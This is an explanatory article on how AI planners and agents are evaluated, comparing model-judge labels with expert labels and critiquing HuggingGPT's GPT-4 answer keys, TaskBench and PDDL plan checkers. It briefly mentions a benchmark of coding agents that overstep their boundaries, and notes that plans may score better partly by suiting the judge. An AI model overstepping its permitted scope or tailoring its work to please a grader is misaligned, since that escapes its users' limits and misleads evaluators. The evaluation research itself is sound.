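# Model-generated labels and expert labels in the evaluation of AI planners and agents

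## What evaluation labels are and how their reliability is measured

To evaluate an AI system, evaluators give it a set of tasks, record what it does and score the results. They use the scores to decide which of two systems is better, or whether a new version is ready for release. Every score depends on a label, the recorded answer or verdict against which evaluators score an output. Anyone can check the label for a sum, but an expert has to decide what counts as right for a legal memo, a research plan or an hour of work by a software agent. Experts are slow and expensive, so evaluators often ask a large language model (a system trained on text, such as OpenAI's GPT-4) to supply the label instead.

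### How an output becomes a score

Much of this testing now concerns agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling tools such as a web browser and using the results to choose the next step. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, provides useful terms for describing these tests. A task is one test with fixed inputs and a criterion of success. A trial is one attempt at the task, and evaluators usually run several because a model's output varies from run to run. Each trial produces a trajectory, the full record of the agent's observations, reasoning and actions, and an outcome, the final state. A grader then scores the trajectory, the outcome or both. The choice matters because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

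Some systems mainly plan. A planner outputs a sequence or graph of steps meant to reach a goal. A controller is a language model that breaks a request into steps and assigns them to tools or other models. In *HuggingGPT* by Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), the controller is ChatGPT. In one example, a user supplies a picture of a person and asks for a new picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose. The controller writes two steps. A pose-detection model extracts the pose, and an image generator then draws the girl from that pose and the user's words. The controller records that the second step depends on the first. With more steps, the dependencies form a graph. *Graphs Meet AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes the usual form as a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from each step to the steps that need its output and never form a loop. Researchers use "planner" loosely,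 though. In *OrchBench* (2026), the planner receives the graph ready-made and decides only which agent does which step and what information passes between them.

Evaluators can label the girl-reading plan in two ways. Before the test, they can write an answer key with the correct output for each item (here, two steps and one dependency) and have a program compare every controller's plan with it. Or they can wait for a plan or the finished picture and give a verdict, which is a label marking that output as a success or a failure. A language model can do either job, and it is usually called a judge when it gives verdicts on other systems' outputs.

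Answer keys and judges go wrong in different ways. A key that is too narrow penalises every system that finds another good answer, in every run of the test. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. A judge could in principle have given credit for that. But a judge assesses each output separately, so it may err more often on one system's outputs than on another's, which is called differential error. Judging can also require many more labels. A hundred tasks need a hundred key entries however many systems are tested, while ten systems with three trials per task produce 3,000 outputs, each needing a verdict.

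### Experts, programs and models

Labels come from programs, experts or models. Programs are the cheapest and most repeatable source. They run software tests, match strings or look up a record, such as a reservation, in a database. They suit tasks where success can be checked automatically, but they tend to reject correct answers in an unforeseen format. Experts can recognise a good answer that nobody anticipated. Models can also judge free-form work, and their cost is closer to that of programs.

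Expert labels cost far more than model-generated ones. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,539 rubric scores (marks against a list of explicit criteria) and 1,530 preferences between pairs of outputs from practising lawyers, and valued the lawyers' time at about $48,500, or roughly $16 a judgement. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of up to $500 an hour for an oncologist. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, the model judge cost $0.27 per report. The reports that human annotators checked had about 300 criteria each, so a verdict on one criterion costs around a tenth of a cent. The lawyers' judgements cost more than ten thousand times as much each, although a lawyer's preference between two memos is worth more than a verdict on one criterion.

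Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organisation RAND found in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026) that their best model grader was at least as accurate as human graders on essays and biology answers, and cost less than a thousandth as much. But the human graders were small groups of administrative and research assistants, so the result supports replacing nonexperts, not specialists.

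Unell and colleagues point out that checking whether a judge agrees with experts requires expert labels, even though the judge was meant to reduce the need for them. Evaluators usually compromise by collecting labels for only a sample of outputs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to validate judges against human judgements on a representative sample. Evaluators must then decide what to compute from the sample.

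### One hundred agent runs

Suppose an expert and a judge each label the same 100 agent runs, and the expert labels 20 as successes and 80 as failures. The counts below are adapted from a proprietary data set that Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) used in *Balanced Accuracy*, with the original counts divided by ten and the items changed to agent runs.

| | Expert: success | Expert: failure | Total |
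|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Judge: failure | 15 | 78 | 93 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of runs on which the two labels match. Here it is 5 + 78 out of 100, or 83%, which is only three percentage points more than a judge would reach by labeling every run "failure" without reading any of them.

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, here 5 of 20, or 0.25. The false-positive rate is the share of real failures that the judge marks as successes, here 2 of 80, or 0.025. Precision is the share of runs marked as successes by the judge that the expert also marked as successes, here 5 of 7, or 0.71. The Youden index, J, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, here 0.225. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one, such as the judge that always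 writes "failure". This is a poor judge, since it missed 15 of the 20 successes, and an evaluator who relied on it would report a 7% success rate for agents that succeed 20% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects percentage agreement for luck. Suppose the two labelled at random but kept their own totals, so that the expert still passed 20% of runs and the judge 7%. They would both pass 0.20 × 0.07 = 0.014 of the runs and both fail 0.80 × 0.93 = 0.744, which gives a chance agreement, Pe, of 0.758. With Po for the observed agreement,

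κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.83 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758) ≈ 0.30.

The judge has covered 30% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

Most of these numbers depend on the agents as well as the judge. The next table keeps the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates fixed and varies only the agents' true success rate.

| Real success rate | Agreement | Precision | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
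| 50% | 61% | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.225 |
| 20% | 83% | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.225 |
| 2% | 96% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.225 |

Agreement rises to 96% only because there are more failures to agree about. An evaluator who tested this judge on weak agents and then used it on strong ones would find lower agreement than the test suggested. J stays the same if the two error rates carry over from one set of agents to another, but that assumption needs checking.

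The choice of measure can also decide which judge an evaluator adopts. In another example from Collot and colleagues, 83 of 1,000 responses break a safety policy. Judge A catches 63 of them and wrongly flags 133 harmless responses. Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. B scores higher on percentage agreement, 90% to 85%, but A scores higher on J, 0.61 to 0.49. Kappa, calculated from the same counts, is also higher for B, 0.42 to 0.38. Collot and colleagues argue for J when the aim is to compare systems, since it measures how much of a real difference between two systems remains despite the judge's errors. In their 100,000 simulated contests among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy, which is J rescaled as (J + 1)/2, found the judge that best ranked five models 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for percentage agreement. The simulation drew error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so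 many of its judges were worse than chance, and the advantage may well be different among judges that an evaluator would seriously consider.

When one label is rare, kappa can be low even though the raters agree on most cases, which is known as the "prevalence paradox". *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, reports a kappa of 0.85 between the model Gemini-3-Flash and human annotators on violations to do with reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rarer kinds of violation. The paper attributes such figures largely to the prevalence paradox. This is only partly right, because kappa and J always have the same sign on a two-by-two table, so rarity can shrink kappa towards zero but cannot make it negative. Suppose that in 100 runs the expert finds two violations and the judge flags two different runs. They agree on 96 runs and kappa is −0.02,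 but the judge has missed every violation. Rarity also makes the estimate depend on very few runs. Some statisticians prefer other coefficients for such cases. In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, two of these, AC1 and the B-statistic, stay close to the raw agreement even where the raters agree on only one of the two labels, so they are no better for an evaluator looking for violations.

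The headline figures do not make clear how much correcting for chance agreement matters in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, and the paper concludes that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench means a kappa of about 0.48. If labels are split evenly between two options, however, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, so chance alone could not produce such a wide gap. Much of the gap probably arises because the raw figure leaves out the pairs that humans called a tie, and a percentage and a kappa are comparable only if they cover the same items.

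### Expert against expert

Even a well-chosen measure of agreement needs a baseline. Experts disagree with one another, so 100% agreement with an expert is the wrong target. If two specialists differ on one item in eight, a judge that differs from either of them on one item in eight does no worse than another specialist would. Evaluators therefore usually have two or more experts label the same items independently, measure how well the experts agree, and compare the judge's agreement with that.

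In *Idea2Plan* (2025), two annotators who graded research plans against yes-or-no criteria agreed 88.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.768. Their percentage agreement was only five points higher than that of the poor judge in the worked table, but their kappa was more than twice as high because the yes and no labels were almost evenly balanced. In *PRBench* (2025), which tests professional reasoning, experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. Two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts at about 0.60, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.535. The OpenAI models therefore matched the experts about as well as another expert would, even though a kappa of 0.60 looks mediocre on its own.

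Agreement between experts is a benchmark for a model judge, but a judge can exceed it. Suppose two experts each give the right yes-or-no label 90% of the time and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time, while a judge that is always right would agree with each of them 90% of the time. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from comparing 54 model judges with three human annotators on 1,994 answers. The humans' average kappa with one another was 0.801, and four judges agreed with the humans more closely than the humans typically agreed with one another. The paper leaves open whether those four judges are more reliable or oversimplify hard cases.

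A judge can also agree well with humans and still be biased in one direction. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the judge's scores agreed with human scores nearly as well as the humans' scores agreed with each other, but the judge was 6.4 percentage points more lenient on average. Differences between human scores go in both directions and partly cancel out over many items, but a judge's leniency does not, so the two error rates belong in a report alongside any single agreement figure.

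A more serious problem is that experts may agree about the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues warn that raters may converge on surface cues only loosely tied to quality, and a judge could pick up the same cues. When experts agree little with each other, a judge can match them without being much use. Anthropic treats low agreement as a fault in the task. By its standard, two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a good task, and vague criteria need rewriting. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) rightly checks expert agreement first. Two experts each graded 48 solutions on a scale from 0 to 7 and then settled their disagreements. The paper uses their agreement before that discussion to justify treating the settled grades as the reference label, which is the label a study takes as correct.

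Comparing a judge with experts is harder when the experts' disagreements have been resolved into a single label. *DRBench Pro* also collects two independent labels per criterion, has a third annotator resolve disagreements, and compares its judges with the result. A resolved label is usually more accurate than any one expert's. In the earlier example, where experts are right 90% of the time, an equally accurate judge would agree with each expert 82% of the time, the same rate at which the experts agree with each other. But it would agree with a perfectly resolved reference 90% of the time, and so appear to be better than the experts. The fair comparison averages the judge's agreement with each individual expert, as *PRBench* and Han and colleagues do.

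## HuggingGPT: testing controllers against plans written by GPT-4

In HuggingGPT, presented at NeurIPS in 2023, Shen and colleagues scored several language models as controllers, first against plans written by GPT-4 and then against a much smaller set of plans from experts. The scores fell sharply against the experts' plans, and two of the weaker models changed places in the ranking.

The system works in four stages. In task planning, the controller reads the user's request and lists the steps, choosing each from 24 supported kinds of task, such as object detection or text-to-speech. In model selection, it picks a model for each step from a shortlist, ranked by downloads, of models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. The chosen models then run, and the controller writes a reply from their results.

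Most of the evaluation covers only the planning stage. Shen and colleagues reason that the plan determines everything the system does afterwards, so the quality of a model's plans can measure its ability as a controller. Testing this way takes little compute, because a program can compare two plans as text without running any image or speech models. But a controller can plan well and still choose an unsuitable model or misreport the results, and a planning score would not detect either failure.

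### The requests and the two answer keys

Shen and colleagues gathered 3,497 user requests. Labelling them all by hand would have been a lot of work, so they had GPT-4 write a plan for each and used those plans as the answer key. The requests comprise 1,450 single-task requests, 1,917 sequential requests (a chain of steps) and 130 graph requests (steps with branching dependencies). These types come from GPT-4's plans, so a mistake by GPT-4 could put a request in the wrong group as well as give it the wrong answer.

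For a more reliable test, expert annotators wrote plans for 46 complex requests, all sequential or graph. None of these is among the 3,497, so no request has both a published GPT-4 label and an expert label.

### How a plan became a score

A single-task plan counts as correct only if it names the same task as the key. For longer plans, precision is the share of the controller's steps that appear in the key, recall is the share of the key's steps that appear in the controller's plan, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Sequential plans also get an edit distance, the number of steps one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the plan into the key. Shen and colleagues scale it from 0 for an identical plan to 1 when nothing matches.

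The plan described earlier for a picture of a girl reading a book had two steps, pose detection and image generation. HuggingGPT's prompt includes a worked example for a very similar request, and that plan has a third step, which writes a caption for the original picture. No later step uses the caption, so the user would get the same picture from either plan. But if the three-step plan were the answer key, the two-step plan would have a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8, and it would fail any test that requires an exact match.

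Because a graph request can have several valid plans, Shen and colleagues added a measure for these requests called the GPT-4 Score. GPT-4 judges the controller's plan against the request, without an answer key, and answers yes or no with a reason. They instruct it to check that the steps come from the supported list, that the plan can satisfy the request and that the order makes sense. They also instruct it to ignore each step's arguments, so a plan that sends the wrong picture to an object detector can still pass.

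The method follows *Vicuna* (2023), in which LMSYS, a group of university researchers, announced a chatbot and had GPT-4 rate its answers to 80 questions against those of four other chatbots. LMSYS called this "not yet a rigorous approach" and noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers about coding and mathematics. That is a concern for HuggingGPT because its plans are structured lists of function calls, which look more like code than conversation. Shen and colleagues also caution that the GPT-4 Score is not always correct. They mention a high correlation, presumably with human judgement, but give no figure.

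### Scores under each key

The main comparison covers GPT-3.5 (the model then behind ChatGPT) and two small open models, Alpaca-7b from Stanford and Vicuna-7b from LMSYS. The paper tests GPT-4 only on the expert-labelled requests. Edit distance on sequential requests and F1 on graph requests are the two measures reported for both the GPT-4 labels and the expert labels.

| Controller | Sequential edit distance, GPT-4's labels | Sequential edit distance, experts' labels | Graph F1, GPT-4's labels | Graph F1, experts' labels |
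|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7b | 0.83 | 0.96 | 20.59 | 4.17 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.80 | 0.89 | 18.66 | 7.84 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 51.91 | 16.45 |
| GPT-4 | – | 0.61 | – | 49.28 |

(A lower edit distance is better.)

GPT-3.5 scores well above the two open models in every column. On single-task requests, which only GPT-4 labelled, its choice of task matches the label 52.62% of the time, against 23.86% for Vicuna and 6.48% for Alpaca. Choosing between GPT-4's labels and the experts' therefore doesn't change the finding that GPT-3.5 planned better than these small open models in 2023.

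However, GPT-3.5's graph F1 is less than a third as high under the experts' labels as under GPT-4's. An evaluator with only GPT-4's larger data set would think that GPT-3.5 got about half of a complex plan right, rather than that it was close to useless, as the experts' data set suggests.

GPT-4's results are the most direct evidence of the answer key's quality. Its plans were correct by the experts' labels on only 41.36% of sequential requests and 58.33% of graph requests. If GPT-4 had done equally badly on the 3,497 requests, experts would have written a different plan for well over a thousand of them. It probably did better, because many of those requests need only one step. Also, a plan that differs from the experts' plan isn't always wrong.

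### What 46 requests can establish

These percentages come from very few requests. The appendix lists 24 sequential and 22 graph requests in the expert set, but the two counts are probably swapped. The graph accuracies of Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are 4.17%, 20.83% and 58.33%, which match 1, 5 and 14 out of 24, but no whole numbers out of 22. GPT-3.5's sequential accuracy, 18.18%, matches 4 out of 22 but no whole number out of 24.

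No whole number out of 22 or 24 gives GPT-4's 41.36% on sequential requests, or Vicuna's 7.45% on sequential and 10.12% on graph requests. These figures could be averages over repeated runs, although Shen and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how much their output varies, to zero. The appendix also gives the expert plans an average of 2.00 steps and a maximum of 12, but if every plan has at least two steps and one has 12, the average over 46 plans cannot be below 2.2. These discrepancies don't change which model came first, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

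With 22 or 24 requests in a group, one request moves accuracy by more than four percentage points. The usual way to express such uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval that extends about two standard errors either side of the score. This formula relies on a normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that it works badly on small tests. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, it gave some models intervals that ran below 0% or above 100%, and others intervals of zero width. In the paper's simulations, even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

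Both failures would occur here. Alpaca got none of the sequential requests right, so the usual formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if 22 failures had proved that it could never succeed. For its single success on graph requests, the interval starts at about −4%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays between 0% and 100%. The Wilson intervals for the expert-labelled graph requests are wide:

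| Controller | Correct graph plans | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7b | 1 of 24 | 4% | 1–20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 of 24 | 21% | 9–40% |
| GPT-4 | 14 of 24 | 58% | 39–76% |

GPT-4's lead of nine requests over GPT-3.5 is unlikely to be luck, especially since both models planned the same requests. But the true rate at which GPT-4 matches the experts could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%, which is too wide a range to judge how good a labeller it is.

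### Different labels or harder requests?

GPT-3.5's graph F1 fell from about 52 with GPT-4's labels to 16 with the experts' labels, but the requests changed too. Shen and colleagues chose complex requests for the experts, and a controller would do worse on harder requests even if GPT-4's labels were perfect, so the fall can't be attributed to better labels alone.

It is unclear how much harder the experts' requests were. They are shorter on average than the others (a length of 10.20 against 13.26), and their plans average about 2.0 steps. Plans in GPT-4's key average 1.82 steps overall, but excluding the 1,450 single-task requests raises that to about 2.4, more than in the expert set. Length is a crude measure of difficulty, and the figures for the expert plans are suspect. Still, the published statistics give little support to the idea that difficulty explains the whole fall.

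The pattern across models is also inconclusive. In a separate experiment using GPT-4's labels, Shen and colleagues varied the worked examples in the prompt. With examples covering ten types of task, GPT-4 had a graph F1 of 66.90 and GPT-3.5 had 64.24. Under the experts' labels, the figures are 49.28 and 16.45. GPT-4's labels may have hidden a large difference between the models, or the requests in the larger set may have been easy enough for both. The prompts may also have differed.

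A check requiring little extra work could have distinguished between these explanations. GPT-4 planned all 46 of the experts' requests when it was tested as a controller, and those plans could have served as a second answer key. Scoring GPT-3.5, Vicuna and Alpaca against both keys on the same 46 requests would have held difficulty constant. Shen and colleagues do not report this comparison, so we can't tell from their data how much of the fall comes from the labels.

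### More than one good plan

A good plan can be marked wrong even when an expert wrote the answer key. Asked to describe a picture in as much detail as possible, HuggingGPT ran five steps: captioning, classification, object detection, segmentation and visual question answering. A sensible person might have left out segmentation or stopped after three steps. Likewise, either an object detector or a visual question answering model could count the objects in a picture, but exact matching accepts only the one in the answer key.

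GPT-4's mismatches with the experts therefore include both bad plans and good plans that the experts did not write. Shen and colleagues do not report how often two experts' plans matched, so GPT-4's 58% on graph requests has no human baseline. TaskBench, a later benchmark from several of the same researchers, avoids part of the problem by starting with a plan and generating a request to fit it.

### GPT-4 against its own labels

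The experiment with different worked examples also hints at how stable GPT-4's labels are. GPT-4 wrote the whole answer key for the single-task requests. When Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a controller on them, it named the task in the key 65.59% of the time with examples covering two types of task, 66.83% with six and 67.52% with ten.

A model scored against its own answers might be expected to get close to 100%. GPT-4 probably fell short because it gave different answers when the prompt changed, so about a third of the single-task labels probably depend on how the question was asked. This is an inference, as Shen and colleagues do not present the result as a test of consistency. Their labelling prompt may have contained information that the controller's prompt lacked, and OpenAI may have updated GPT-4 between the two runs.

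If the inference is right, GPT-3.5's 52.62% on these requests should be compared with the 67.52% scored by GPT-4, which wrote the key, rather than with 100%. Some of GPT-3.5's "errors" would be on requests where GPT-4 also gave a different answer on another occasion. The prompt had a large effect on graph requests as well. GPT-3.5's graph F1 was 43.42 with two types of example and 64.24 with ten, a difference of 21 points under the same key, while the gap between Alpaca and Vicuna on this measure is two points.

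### Alpaca and Vicuna change places

Alpaca has a higher graph F1 than Vicuna when scored against GPT-4's labels (20.59 to 18.66), but a lower one when scored against the experts' labels (4.17 to 7.84). Using model-generated labels therefore seems to have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

The expert-labelled side of that comparison is weak because Alpaca got one graph request right and Vicuna's accuracy corresponds to between two and three. A couple of different answers could have reversed the order again. All the comparisons of the two models are more informative together. The last two rows come from a human evaluation that used the larger, 13-billion-parameter versions of both models.

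| Measure (%, or F1 × 100) | Source of the label | Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task accuracy | GPT-4's key | 6.48 | 23.86 |
| Sequential F1 | GPT-4's key | 22.80 | 22.89 |
| Graph F1 | GPT-4's key | 20.59 | 18.66 |
| Graph plans judged correct | GPT-4's verdicts (GPT-4 Score) | 13.14 | 19.17 |
| Graph F1 | Experts' key | 4.17 | 7.84 |
| Rational plans, 13b versions | Experts' verdicts | 32.17 | 58.41 |
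| Requests satisfied, 13b versions | Experts' verdicts | 6.92 | 15.64 |

Alpaca leads in only one row, where plans are matched against GPT-4's. Vicuna leads on the GPT-4 Score, even though the labels again come from GPT-4 and the requests are again graph requests from the larger set. The order of the two models can therefore change without any expert being involved, because GPT-4 judges the plans instead of writing a key. That makes it hard to blame the reversal on GPT-4's poor judgement, and matching against a single key is at least as plausible an explanation. Most of Alpaca's lead comes from precision (16.18% to 13.97%, with recall almost equal), which means that a larger share of Vicuna's steps were absent from GPT-4's plans. Some of those steps may have been harmless extras like the unused caption.

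The gap in the GPT-4 Score may also be due to chance. It amounts to about eight plans out of 130, which is well within sampling error if the two scores are treated as independent samples. On this evidence, the two models are too close on graph planning to rank with either key.

Another reason to be careful about using GPT-4 to label plans from any of these models is that the controllers may share its errors, which would then count as correct. Stanford trained Alpaca on text generated by an OpenAI model, and LMSYS trained Vicuna on ChatGPT conversations.

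### The human evaluation

Shen and colleagues also had three experts evaluate HuggingGPT on 130 varied requests. The experts judged whether each plan could run (the passing rate), whether it was a reasonable response to the request (rationality) and whether the final result satisfied the user (the success rate). The published figures are averages over the three experts.

| Controller | Plan can run | Plan is rational | Request satisfied |
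|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13b | 51.04% | 32.17% | 6.92% |
| Vicuna-13b | 79.41% | 58.41% | 15.64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.22% | 78.47% | 63.08% |

These verdicts support the coarse ordering in the rest of the paper. GPT-3.5 is far ahead of both open models, as it was under GPT-4's labels and the experts' key, and this evaluation covers more requests and does not need a key. It did not include GPT-4, so it cannot confirm GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5.

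The experts' ratings were also far more generous than scores based on the expert-written key. The experts judged 78% of GPT-3.5's plans rational, but only about 20% of its plans for the 46 complex requests were correct by the key. The experts rated plans for easier requests, which must explain some of the difference, and the key's narrowness probably explains some of the rest.

The last column lets us test the premise that planning quality measures a model's ability as a controller. The models rank in the same order on plans and results, so the premise holds for ranking. However, while Vicuna produced rational plans about three-quarters as often as GPT-3.5, it satisfied users only a quarter as often. Shen and colleagues report model-selection scores only for GPT-3.5, so we can't tell from their figures where Vicuna's reasonable plans went wrong. An evaluator who scored only the plans, even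 with perfect labels, would have greatly underestimated GPT-3.5's advantage.

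## Other ways to label plans: generated requests, human review and program checks

HuggingGPT's labels could be no better than GPT-4's planning, because GPT-4 had to solve each request to label it. Researchers have since tried choosing a plan first and then generating a request to fit it, having people review a model's drafts, and simulating the plan with a program. Simulation gives the most reliable labels, but it works only for tasks that someone has described formally.

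### Writing the request to fit the plan

*TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) starts from a tool graph, in which each node is a tool and an arrow joins two tools that can run one after the other. For tools from Hugging Face, an arrow means the first tool produces the type of data the second accepts. A program samples a small piece of this graph, which may be a single tool, a chain or a branching graph of up to ten tools. GPT-4 writes a request that calls for those tools. It then fills in what the sample lacks, such as file names, and writes the finished plan.

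GPT-4 therefore only has to describe a plan rather than find one, though it can still describe it badly. As a safeguard, either a set of rules or a language model compares the finished plan with the sampled tools and arrows. Human experts also reviewed requests of various sizes. The rules can detect a plan that differs from the sample, but not a request that fits the plan poorly.

Some samples are hard to describe sensibly. For everyday services such as web search and shopping, the graph has 40 tools and 1,560 arrows, which is every possible ordered pair. The sampled order is therefore arbitrary, and GPT-4 has to invent a reason for it. Many of the sampled arrows probably can't be worked out from the request. This may explain why, on branching requests for these services, GPT-4 chose the tools in the answer key almost perfectly (an F1 of 96) but did much worse at recovering the arrows between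 them (an F1 of 42).

Three experts rated 50 of the items from 1 to 5. The requests scored higher for naturalness (3.89 against 2.18) and complexity (4.01 against 2.01) than those in items for which GPT-4 chose the tools itself. The plans fitted their requests about equally well in both cases (3.66 against 3.64). Maintaining that fit on harder requests has some value, but starting from the plan did not make the labels noticeably more accurate.

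In a separate check, the labelling team found errors in 18 of 148 sampled items, or 12% (95% Wilson interval 8% to 18%). In one of the faulty items, the user wants to find articles about climate change, analyse their sentiment and translate any that aren't in English. The plan in the answer key runs the sentiment analysis first and sends its output, rather than the articles, to the translator, so a controller that sensibly translated the articles first would lose marks.

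Shen and colleagues also report strong agreement with human evaluation, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89 and a Spearman's rho of 0.78. Both statistics measure how closely TaskBench's ranking of language models matches a human ranking, not how many labels are correct. An answer key with one wrong label in eight can still produce the correct ranking if the errors lower every model's score by about the same amount.

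The two figures are also inconsistent. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order in both lists minus the share in opposite orders. For multimedia tools, the paper gives a tau of 0.83 and a rho of 0.62, but without ties, rho cannot be lower than (3τ − 1)/2, or about 0.75 here. A table caption describes tau as the proportion of aligned pairs, and if the published tau values are such proportions, the figures are consistent. The average of 0.89 then corresponds to a true tau of about 0.77, and the human and TaskBench rankings differ on one pair of models in nine. That is still good agreement, but many of the pairs must have been easy to order because the models ranged from GPT-4 to Llama-2-13b.

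### Model drafts with human review

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) put much more human work into each label in *Agent Planning Benchmark*. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make items from existing tests harder. One original task was to work out from the menu how much the beer on a table costs. The new version adds a service charge, sales tax, a possible discount, the beer's country of origin and a bill split three ways, and the recorded solution grows from 5 steps to 11.

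A program then removes items that call undefined tools, and a language model checks for unrealistic requests and faulty solutions. Finally, two authors from a team of three independently review each of the 1,109 base items, and the third settles disagreements. If one author corrects an item, a different author checks it again.

This thorough process should catch errors like the misplaced translation in TaskBench. But the reviewers were not specialists in everything they reviewed, since the benchmark's 22 categories include financial modelling, legal analysis and health. Reviewers who check a draft instead of writing a plan from scratch can also see that the draft works without noticing that another plan would work too.

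Sun and colleagues deal with this by treating the reviewed plan as one valid solution. They give that plan to their usual judge, Gemini 3 Pro, and instruct it to accept any other plan that would accomplish the task. Of the 267 plans that human annotators marked as correct, 54 took a different route from the reviewed plan, so an evaluator who required a match would have failed a fifth of the correct plans.

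They also tested whether plans with better labels lead to better results, using 400 tasks in two simulated environments. A model drafted a plan, Gemini 3 Pro described the faults without revealing the solution, and the model revised the plan once. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the planner in one environment, the share of plans judged correct rose from 43.0% to 83.5%, but the average reward for carrying out the task only rose from 0.62 to 0.69. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but some of the improvement in the labels may come from plans that suit the judge, because Gemini 3 Pro supplied the criticism and was also the benchmark's usual judge.

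### Simulating a plan

A program can check a plan without an answer key if someone first describes the task formally. The usual language for this is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL description lists the objects, the starting state, the goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true for the action to happen, and effects, which change the state.

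Suppose there are three blocks. C sits on A, while A and B sit on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The only action is to move one block, either to the table or onto another block. Nothing may be on top of the block that moves, and nothing may be on top of the block where it lands. A planner proposes three moves:

| Step | Are the preconditions true? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
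| 1. Move C to the table | Yes, nothing is on C | A, B and C are all on the table |
| 2. Move A onto B | Yes, nothing is on A or B | A is on B, C is on the table |
| 3. Move B onto C | No, A is on B | The checker rejects the plan |

The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) reads each action, tests its preconditions against the current state, and tests at the end whether the goal has been met.

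Swapping steps 2 and 3 makes the plan valid. Both versions contain the same steps, so if the valid plan were the answer key, the invalid one would get a perfect F1 under HuggingGPT's scoring, though edit distance would show the difference. The checker also accepts valid plans that don't match the answer key. For example, a planner could move C onto B first, then to the table, and finish as before. *ProtoReasoning* (2025) accepts any plan that passes VAL, a widely used checking program, and needs no reference plan unless the task also requires an optimal plan.

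PlanBench (Valmeekam et al., 2023) applied such tasks to language models. The early results were poor, and "LLMs still can't plan" became a slogan. PlanBench's block problems were small, with at most five blocks and shortest solutions of at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used up to 477 blocks, along with seven other kinds of task, and checked every plan with VAL. Out of 360 tasks, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205, the best conventional planning program solved 234 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the meaningful names. No expert or model judged any of these plans, so the improvement can't come from a lenient judge or a narrow answer key.

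### What a checker leaves open

VAL checks a plan against the formal task it receives, which may not be the task the user had in mind. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites results from the Planetarium benchmark, in which models translated descriptions into PDDL. Most of the translations were valid PDDL, but only 24.8% to 34.2% described the right task. A plan for a wrongly translated task could pass VAL and still be useless to the user.

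Newer models can do much better, at least on clearly specified puzzles. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5.4 translated problems into PDDL, repaired its translations and passed them to a planning program. The success rate was 100% on three sets of PlanBench problems and 90% on a fourth. Everyday requests are harder to translate because people leave things out.

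A valid plan can still be a poor one. Corrêa and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved block problems by putting every block on the table and starting again, even where part of the tower could have stayed. The checker in *LexiCon* (2025) can detect such waste because it compares a valid plan's length with the best possible, and it labels each plan invalid, suboptimal or optimal. But it can only account for drawbacks that someone has written into the task. If a delivery task doesn't specify acceptable hours, the checker could label the shortest route optimal even if the parcel would arrive at three in the morning.

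Some requests have no goal that a program could test, such as a HuggingGPT user's request for a picture to be described in as much detail as possible. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses checklists instead for planning problems in ordinary language. Each of its 467 problems, on subjects such as staff rotas and emergency response, has a list of requirements, and a language model, GPT-oss-120b, judges whether a plan meets each one. This method differs from that of the similarly named PlanBench. The scores depend on the model used as the judge.

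| Model | Plans that meet every requirement | Average share of requirements met |
|---|---|---|
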